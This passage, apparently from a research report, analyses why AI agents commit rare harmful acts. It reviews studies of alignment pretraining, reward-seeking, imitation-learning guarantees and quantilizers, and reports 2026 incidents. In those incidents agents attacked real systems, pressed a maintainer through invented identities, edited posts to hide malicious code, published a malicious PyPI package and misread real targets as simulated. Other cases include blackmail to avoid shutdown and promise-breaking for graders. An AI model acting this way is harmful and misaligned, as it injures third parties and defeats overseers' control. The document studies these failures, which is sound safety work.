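Developers can try to change which characters the model associates with an AI assistant, rather than penalising bad acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They asked each base model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action. In one question, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it.

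A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%, while the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. On questions about situations the documents didn't cover, those about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, and those about badly behaved AIs made no difference.

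Much of the benefit survived post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. When Tice and colleagues spread the bad documents throughout pre-training, the post-trained model also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that the model has learned to recognise. But adding the bad documents only near the end of pre-training produced a worse assistant after post-training.

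Two-way choices by small models are weak evidence about rare actions, and a 9% rate is far from rare. The good documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

Anthropic found that expectations from pre-training can also affect a commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The paper concluded that the safety training was largely to blame because almost all of it was chats without tools. When a Claude model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

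Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its average rate of misbehaviour, across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. Good actions alone were weak evidence about the assistant's character, perhaps because many sorts of character might decline to blackmail someone on a given day, and the assistant's reasons narrow down which sort it is.

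A very different dataset worked as well with 3 million tokens as the scenarios did with 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, without using tools or facing temptation itself. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, so the benefit depended more on the quality of the answers than on their subject.

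The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. The blackmail test showed no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations.

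In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness, so this was an easy test. In a separate project on automating alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

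### Training a model to stay in character

Even if fine-tuning left a harmful author's weight unchanged, it could reduce the chance of harm in a run by making the model keep the same author throughout. In the earlier example, this alone lowered the chance of any harm over 10,000 actions from 9.5% to 0.1%.

When a language model plays a patient in therapy, it often drops its persona abruptly. A depressed patient, for example, may become cheerful after a few kind words. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stay in persona as a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy, each with a written persona. A judge model checked each of its lines against the persona, and the reward was the share of lines that were consistent.

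Consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, compared with the original model. In an earlier round of tests, the original model scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66. Scores can't go above 1, so the gains must be relative, and similar starting points would put the trained model at about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The trained model also stayed consistent as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns, and did better than models trained on the same task by supervised fine-tuning.

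That would be a large improvement for a simulated patient, but a score of 0.98 still means that one line in 50 doesn't fit the persona. An agent with the same score would be out of character in about 200 of 10,000 actions, though few of those would be harmful. The training also rewards consistency in any persona, so if a run began with a malicious character, it would help the model keep playing it. It gives no direct control once the run has begun, unlike activation capping, which holds a model near the Assistant while it writes.

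### What reinforcement learning can add

So far, fine-tuning has mostly changed the weights of characters that were already in the mixture. The formula for the optimum also only reweights outputs, because an output with zero probability in the original model keeps zero probability. But the weights can change so much that behaviour hardly any human author would show becomes routine if graders reward it. For example, if β is 1, an output with a probability of one in a billion and a reward 20 higher than the alternatives ends up with a probability of about 33%.

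One such behaviour is working out what the grader wants and doing that instead of what the developer or user wants. It may have started as an ordinary human character, since many students write for the examiner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and studies whether reinforcement learning strengthens it. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run for capabilities, with no safety training.

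A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

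| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in a test in which the model could falsify a report. The models also increasingly followed the grader on trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed much less. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority they had read about.

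In another test, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b with one that had learned to cheat on its tasks for reward. The cheating version shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary one. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

These were research versions with implanted beliefs, so the rates don't apply to any model the public uses. The results show how training can create a harmful tendency that is common in some circumstances and absent in others. With the belief that graders wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early version did. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

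Further training may not remove the tendency. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns the same reward as one that aims to do the right thing, so the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that graders penalise broken promises in that kind of task.

### Does the tail shrink or move?

Fine-tuning greatly reduces harm in situations that resemble its examples, and sometimes in very different ones, as with the advice dataset. Harm is more likely to remain where the model's context resembles bad training data, where safety training had no examples, or where the model predicts that a grader will reward the harmful action.

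We don't know how much fine-tuning reduces rare harmful acts, because these experiments measured much more common ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested three copies of the model trained on insecure code and then on good chats, collecting 100 answers from each copy to each of eight questions. Even if all 2,400 answers had been harmless, the 3/N rule would show only that the rate of harmful answers to those questions was below about 0.13%. An agent that did harm in 0.13% of its actions would almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 actions.

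Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm with each action, and fine-tuning makes harm 1,000 times rarer in the 99% of contexts that are familiar. If nothing changes in the other 1%, the overall rate falls by a factor of about 90, and more than 90% of the remaining harm comes from unfamiliar contexts. If training also links some of those contexts to a bad character, raising the chance of harm in the unfamiliar 1% to one in 1,000, the overall rate returns to about one in 100,000. Tests in familiar contexts would still show a thousandfold improvement.

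## What can be proved about an agent that imitates people?

Tests are a poor way to rule out very rare harm, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees instead. Imitation is an obvious candidate because an agent that does only what trustworthy people would do should be about as safe as they are.

### Copying a trusted group

In the blog post *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen proposed putting a group of willing people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and videos, and recording what they typed in response. An algorithm would learn the most probable model of the group's behaviour, and developers would freeze the model once they were satisfied. They could then run many copies of it at much faster than human speed. Cohen hoped that these copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, without being dangerous themselves.

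If, in every situation, an imitator takes each action with the same probability as the people it imitates, every possible run is as likely as it would be with those people in control. Such a perfect imitator therefore does each kind of harm exactly as often as they would. How much harm that is depends on who is imitated. A perfect imitator of public web text, where 2% to 4% of pages are toxic, also imitates the toxic authors. A perfect imitator of careful people still makes their occasional mistakes.

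Running many fast copies also makes rare human mistakes frequent. Suppose a careful person makes one disastrous mistake in a career of 50,000 working hours. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 hours of human work every hour, so they would make such a mistake about every five hours.

Commenters on the post raised other problems. People may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, such as controlling thousands of fast copies of themselves. An accurate imitator might take longer to build than a dangerous AI, because it has to reproduce details of human psychology that an AI pursuing a goal could ignore. A learning algorithm might learn to plan before it learned how limited and half-hearted human planning is. Cohen replied that the recordings would quickly rule out any model of people as ruthless planners, since nobody in them tries to seize power. One commenter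 answered that a neural network could still pass through a dangerous stage during training.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the argument more carefully. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very bad imitation of one. They consider the objection that an imitator might conclude that it is writing a story about an AI takeover and act it out. They answer that human novelists don't know how to take over the world, so the character's plan wouldn't work outside the story.

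That answer is convincing for a takeover, but not for the smaller harms an agent can do. Any novelist with some technical knowledge can write a command that deletes a database, and the command would work if an agent ran it. The historical argument also has a gap, because nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so we can't learn from history what people would do with it.

### How mistakes build up

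Real imitators make mistakes, and a mistake can put them in situations that their training recordings don't cover. For example, a self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers learns little about getting out of a ditch, because good drivers rarely end up in one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of actions in a run, and let ε be the chance that the imitator chooses wrongly in a situation that the person would have reached. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from its first mistake, so every later action is wrong too. The expected number of wrong actions is then at most

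ε·[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ T²ε/2

which is within their general bound of T²ε. They also proposed training in which the learner gradually takes over from the person, so that it gets practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Where an agent can recover from mistakes, this lowers the bound to about Tε. With 1,000 actions and an error rate of one in 100,000, T²ε is 10 wrong actions and Tε is 0.01.

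The square comes from counting every wrong action after the first. Even without the special training, the chance of making at least one mistake is at most Tε, because the imitator stays in familiar situations until it makes one. Learning to recover from mistakes therefore doesn't help if a single mistake can be a disaster.

Later work found conditions under which the length of the run doesn't matter. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained with the same loss as language models. For a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the imitator's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

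8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of models the algorithm chooses from, and R is the largest possible total reward for a run. T doesn't appear. If the person acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of n.

They also show that the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between the person's runs and the imitator's, is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the person acts at random. Here |Π| is the number of models the algorithm chooses from and n is the number of recorded runs. If the person never does some harmful act, the imitator's chance of doing it in a run is therefore within the same limit. With a billion models, about 47,000 recorded runs bring the limit down to 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether each run has 100 actions or 10,000.

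For a real language model, the formula requires far more data. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so by the same calculation it would need about 22 trillion recorded runs. Networks probably need much less data than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues did find that imitators got no worse as runs got longer. Their simple tests on text gave similar but less clear-cut results.

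The theorem also assumes that one of the models describes the person exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where none does, which is more likely for a network of limited size trained on the whole internet. Even if some available model comes close to the true distribution over runs, training on next-token prediction can select a much worse one, whose squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution grows in proportion to the length of the run until it reaches a constant. They prove that no training method that adds up losses token by token can avoid this growth in general. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they describe requires far too much computation. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard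 assumption from cryptography.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the imitator predicts the recorded actions well, and that longer recordings don't help. Language-model agents choose from a finite set of tokens, so this result mainly concerns robots.

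### What a low prediction loss allows

Developers can measure a model's loss, but not how far its distribution over whole runs is from the true one. Suppose people never do some harmful act B. Let ε be the model's excess loss, which is its average loss per action on human histories minus the lowest possible loss. ε equals the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, in nats per action.

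Now imagine a model that imitates people perfectly, except that it gives B a probability b after every history and scales down all other actions by a factor of 1 − b to make room. Since people never do B, the only effect on the loss is from the scaling, which adds −log(1 − b) per action. Setting this equal to ε gives b = 1 − e^(−ε). The model avoids B for T actions with probability (1 − b)^T, so its chance of doing B at least once is

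1 − e^(−Tε)

| Excess loss per action, in nats | Chance of B in 1,000 actions | Chance of B in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

No model with the same excess loss can have a higher chance of doing B. Over a run, the excess losses add up to Tε, which is the KL divergence between people's distribution over whole runs and the model's. That divergence can't increase if we ignore everything about a run except whether B happened. People never do B, so if the model does B with probability P, the remaining divergence is −log(1 − P). This can't exceed Tε, so P can't exceed 1 − e^(−Tε). The limit also covers a model that first makes a harmless mistake and does B only because of it.

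Most of a real model's excess loss probably comes from misjudging which of several harmless actions people would choose, so its chance of doing B could be far lower. A developer can't tell such a model from the one in the calculation by average loss. To guarantee a risk below 0.1% over 10,000 actions from the loss alone, the developer would have to show that the excess is below a ten-millionth of a nat per action. Since an action usually consists of many tokens, the average excess per token would have to be even smaller.

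### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could instead act only when it is sure that the person might do the same. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible models of the person, called the demonstrator, and gives each a weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its own actions don't count as evidence.
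3. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

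Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.1 and that three models disagree about what an office worker would do with an email:

| | Weight | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Model 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Model 3 falls below the threshold because 5% is less than a tenth of the total. The imitator then replies 60% of the time, forwards the email 30% of the time, and asks the worker the other 10% of the time. It never deletes the email by its own choice. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all three models by weight and delete the email about 6% of the time.

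The design works because, as long as the true model of the demonstrator is kept, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is kept for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that the cubes of the imitator's chances of asking add up to a finite number, so it has to ask less and less often.

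They tested the method on an invented travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants and clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator chose from about half a million models. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per simulation, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left.

Their main theorem says that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the imitator. Let p be the event's probability over t steps if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model among those kept throughout, is at most

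t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3·log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³

where s = |A|·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12) and |A| is the number of possible actions. As p approaches zero, the bound does too, but only about as fast as 1 divided by the cube of log(1/p), a rate that mathematicians call polylogarithmic. Making an event a million times rarer adds only about 14 to log(1/p).

This guarantee is extremely weak in practice. A very favourable case would have two possible actions, a starting weight of one half on the true model, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps. Even then, the bound is above 100%, and so rules nothing out, unless the demonstrator's probability is below about 10^(−21,400).

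For harm that takes only one action, the inequality gives a much better bound. The imitator's own probability of a harmful action is at most the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator may also choose a harmful action when the imitator asks for help. If the demonstrator's chance of harm is at most h at every step, whatever has happened before, the total chance of harm at each step is at most 2h. With h at one in a million, the chance of harm in 10,000 actions is at most 2%, plus the chance α/w that the imitator drops the true model. The general theorem gives a much weaker bound because it also covers events that take many actions, where small increases at each step can multiply.

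These results depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet. The imitator's list has to contain an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Developers have to choose α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. The demonstrator must always be available, and an agent that asked for help as often as the one at the travel agency would interrupt them about 150 times in 10,000 actions. Neither the demonstrator nor the environment may react differently depending on who chose an action. Unlike earlier theory, however, the theorems don't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

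### When an optimiser exploits an imitator

Developers usually train an imitator further for reward before deploying it, often with the KL penalty described in the previous section to keep it close to the original. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty does little to restrain a strong optimiser when the original only imitates people.

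Penalizing an agent's KL divergence from the people would be a strict safeguard, because if they never did B, any agent with some chance of doing B would have an infinite divergence from them. Penalizing its divergence from an imitator is a weaker safeguard, because the imitator may give B a small probability. Suppose people never press a certain button, while the imitator and the agent both press it once in 1,000 times. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the imitator's excess loss is only 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

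An agent can always write as one rare author and still diverge little from the mixture of authors. If that author has weight w, the agent's total divergence from the mixture is at most log(1/w), however long the run. For the erratic author in the earlier examples, whose weight is one in 1,000, this bound is 6.9 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per action over 10,000 actions.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies even if nobody in the training data ever behaves badly. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that starts with every computable model of people and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. If an event has never happened before but is easy to describe, such as the first time a computer's clock shows the year 2040, then every model of people has a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's reward almost as well as possible.

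A twin's program is longer than the original by some number of bits, Δ, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until the event happens, the twins make the same predictions as the originals, so data cannot lower their relative weight. An agent that waits for the event and then behaves like the twins incurs a one-time penalty of about Δ bits and can pursue its reward freely from then on. If Δ is 30 bits, the total penalty is about 21 nats. The twins resemble the pretenders Nardo imagined, who behave well until a particular phrase triggers them.

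Δ is the length of the code needed to describe the reward, the event, a search for a good plan, and one number that depends on the target reward and on the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. That number could take a lot of code to describe unless the target happens to make it simple. More training data increases Δ only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, so more data hardly helps.

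They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent based on the same model to play the teacher. The agent received reward when a separate model classified the student's replies as positive. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. Its silence led to silence from the student, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, which established this pattern. The base model then tended to continue the pattern, so the agent needed little further divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.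 When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

Lengthening the conversation under the same total divergence budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less common. A developer who sees a small divergence per token can therefore miss a complete change of character.

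With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model, Mixtral, does in one conversation out of 22,000, since e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one out of 22,000 real conversations, and conclude that the agent exploited the model's uncertainty about people. But they are guessing how rare such conversations are in the data. Text from the web contains broken transcripts and empty templates, and the agent may have found an odd kind of document that Mixtral was imitating correctly.

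The experiment also leaves out important parts of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Silence is a simple strategy, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward, so the result doesn't confirm that the best strategies are usually simple. The theorem guarantees only that a harmful policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it.

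Cohen and colleagues suggest penalising divergence from the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model is among those kept, this imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator stays within the same budget of the demonstrator. The agent therefore never does B if the demonstrator never does. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail to account for the same possibility.

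### Limiting every action at once

A quantilizer limits an optimiser in a different way. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in work that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions that people might take by how well each serves a goal, keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it always picks the best action that they might take.

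Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal property behind the guarantee. If D(a) is the original probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

because the quantilizer keeps actions with a total probability of q and scales them up to add up to one. No harmful action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely. If people do harm once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does harm at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%.

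This guarantee is much stronger than a KL limit of the same size. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log(100), or 4.6 nats, from the original distribution. But an agent constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could raise the probability of the same harmful action from one in 100,000 to about 46%.

The guarantee does not show that people's ordinary behaviour is safe, and over a long run it also depends on whether the quantilizer chooses single actions or whole runs. If it chooses each action separately and does harm once in 1,000 actions, it is almost certain to do harm within 10,000. Each harmful action could also become 100 times as likely, so a plan that needs five in a row could become 100^5, or ten billion, times as likely. If it chooses between whole runs, the chance of harm in a run rises at most a hundredfold. The erratic author's 0.1% could then become 10%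 when each run has one author. When a new author is drawn at every step, the original chance is already 9.5%, and the limit has no effect because a hundred times that is more than 100%.

Choosing between whole runs is also harder. A developer could generate 100 complete runs and pick the best, which would make any harmful run at most 100 times as likely. But an agent acting in the real world can't carry out 100 runs and undo 99 of them, so it would need an accurate simulation.

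Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simple games where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. Agents that simply maximised the stated reward exploited this difference in all three games, and quantilizers outperformed them. In a hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

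A quantilizer built on a language model multiplies the model's rate of harm, which can be higher than people's. Suppose people never do B, but the model has an excess loss of 0.00001 nats per action and does B about once in 100,000 actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then do B once in 1,000 actions.

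## Are the harmful acts seen in long agent runs the work of rare characters?

The erratic author in the earlier examples does harm by chance, at any point in a run, and without needing a reason. We can compare this example with real cases from 2026, when several agents attacked real computer systems and researchers reran some of those attacks under changed conditions. Most of the well-documented cases look more like the work of an ordinary agent that wouldn't give up on its task than the work of a rare character.

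### Four explanations

A harmful act could come from a rare character, from the pursuit of a goal, from a forgotten instruction or from a plain mistake. We would expect a different pattern in each case:

| Source of the harm | How often it happens | What the acts have in common | What would prevent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare character | Rarely, in most kinds of task | They suit the character, whether or not they help with the task | Drawing another character |
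| Goal pursuit | Often in some situations, almost never in others | They help to finish the task | An easier task, or permission to stop |
| Forgotten instruction | More often as the instruction gets further back | They break that instruction | Repeating the instruction |
| Plain mistake | Here and there, more on hard tasks | Nothing | Better information |

Harmful acts should cluster within a run whether they come from a rare character or are steps in a plan, so clustering can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test is whether obstacles make harmful acts more common, since a spiteful author should be about as spiteful on an easy task as on an impossible one.

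A high rate of harm is evidence against a *rare* character being the cause, but not against characters being the cause in general, because the weights in a mixture depend on the context. If a prompt reads like the opening of a burglar's memoir, the model is likely to continue it as a burglar.

### An attack on a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI let them use the internet to download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

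| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

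Nine runs in 43 is 21%. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of drawing a malicious character, the chance of nine or more such runs would be less than one in a billion billion. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An attack in one run could thus make attacks in later runs more likely. The earlier calculation for a thousand runs did not account for this.

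Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 belonged to one sustained effort, and AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An obstacle like this should affect the agent's behavior if it is pursuing a goal. But the obstacle can't be the whole cause, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

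Forgetting explains even less here, because AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone. It had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

### What happens when the run is replayed?

In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 attacked. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), AISI gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out.

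Anthropic also restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The 83% is weaker evidence against a rare character than it looks. Suppose the original run had drawn a malicious character at the start and kept it. The transcript would contain plenty of evidence of that character, and a replay from the middle would bring it back nearly every time. A replay measures how firmly the context fixes the model's behaviour from that point on, but not how often the model would reach that point. The transcript alone isn't enough to produce the attack, though, since other models given the same text mostly didn't attack.

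To measure how often a model reaches the point of taking a harmful action, researchers have to run it from the start of a task. Anthropic (2026) did this in September, in an assessment of some earlier incidents, using a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so any character responsible for those actions wasn't rare in that situation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would take such an action against a real target.

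Models from more than one company show this behaviour. According to its list of publications, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted the same type of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Seven runs in 481 million

The incidents Anthropic assessed in September came from its own hacking tests. It had told Claude models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. To see how common this was, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found four incidents across seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

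Only seven of the 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, were harmful runs, mostly because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The seven runs also have too much in common to be chance appearances of a very rare character. All came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and four were runs of a single exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company each time.

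The longest attack that Anthropic describes in detail is an example of persistence. Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It read that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public site that programmers install most Python software from. It decided to register the name and publish malicious code under it.

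The run lasted 1,881 actions. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. It then spent hundreds of actions trying to get an email address that PyPI would accept, which included searching for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It published the package around action 1,400, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

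In this run, the model formed a plan within its first 70 actions and kept to it for well over a thousand more, through at least one compaction of the context. If the model had sampled a new author at every step, the run should have contained a single bad act or several unrelated ones. A run with one author throughout would also look like this, but that author would have to be someone who wanted to win the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued goals beyond its assigned task, tried to hide what it had done, or coordinated with other agents.

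### Were these attacks mistakes?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If it sincerely believed this, its mistake about the facts is enough to explain the attack, without a malicious character or reckless goal.

Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real on only 1% of its actions, called it simulated on 72%, and ignored the question on the rest. The Indian Express reports a similar imbalance in AISI's replays, where Mythos 5 wrongly argued that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite error, which plain mistakes should sometimes produce.

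Changing the evidence also changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the run from action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, with added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed near 45%. In one replay it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation.

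But when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A saboteur would have had no reason to avoid the real host. The model seems to have had some aversion to real harm but to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

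Other models in the same set of incidents made different errors. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model was substantially less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7's error was closer to a careless mistake than anything Mythos 5 did.

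### Giving the agent a way out

If an agent does harm because it can't finish its task any other way, letting it stop should prevent the harm. Anthropic tested this with an unreleased research model whose assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. In the original run, the model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could see was real, decided it was a sealed replica, and broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers.

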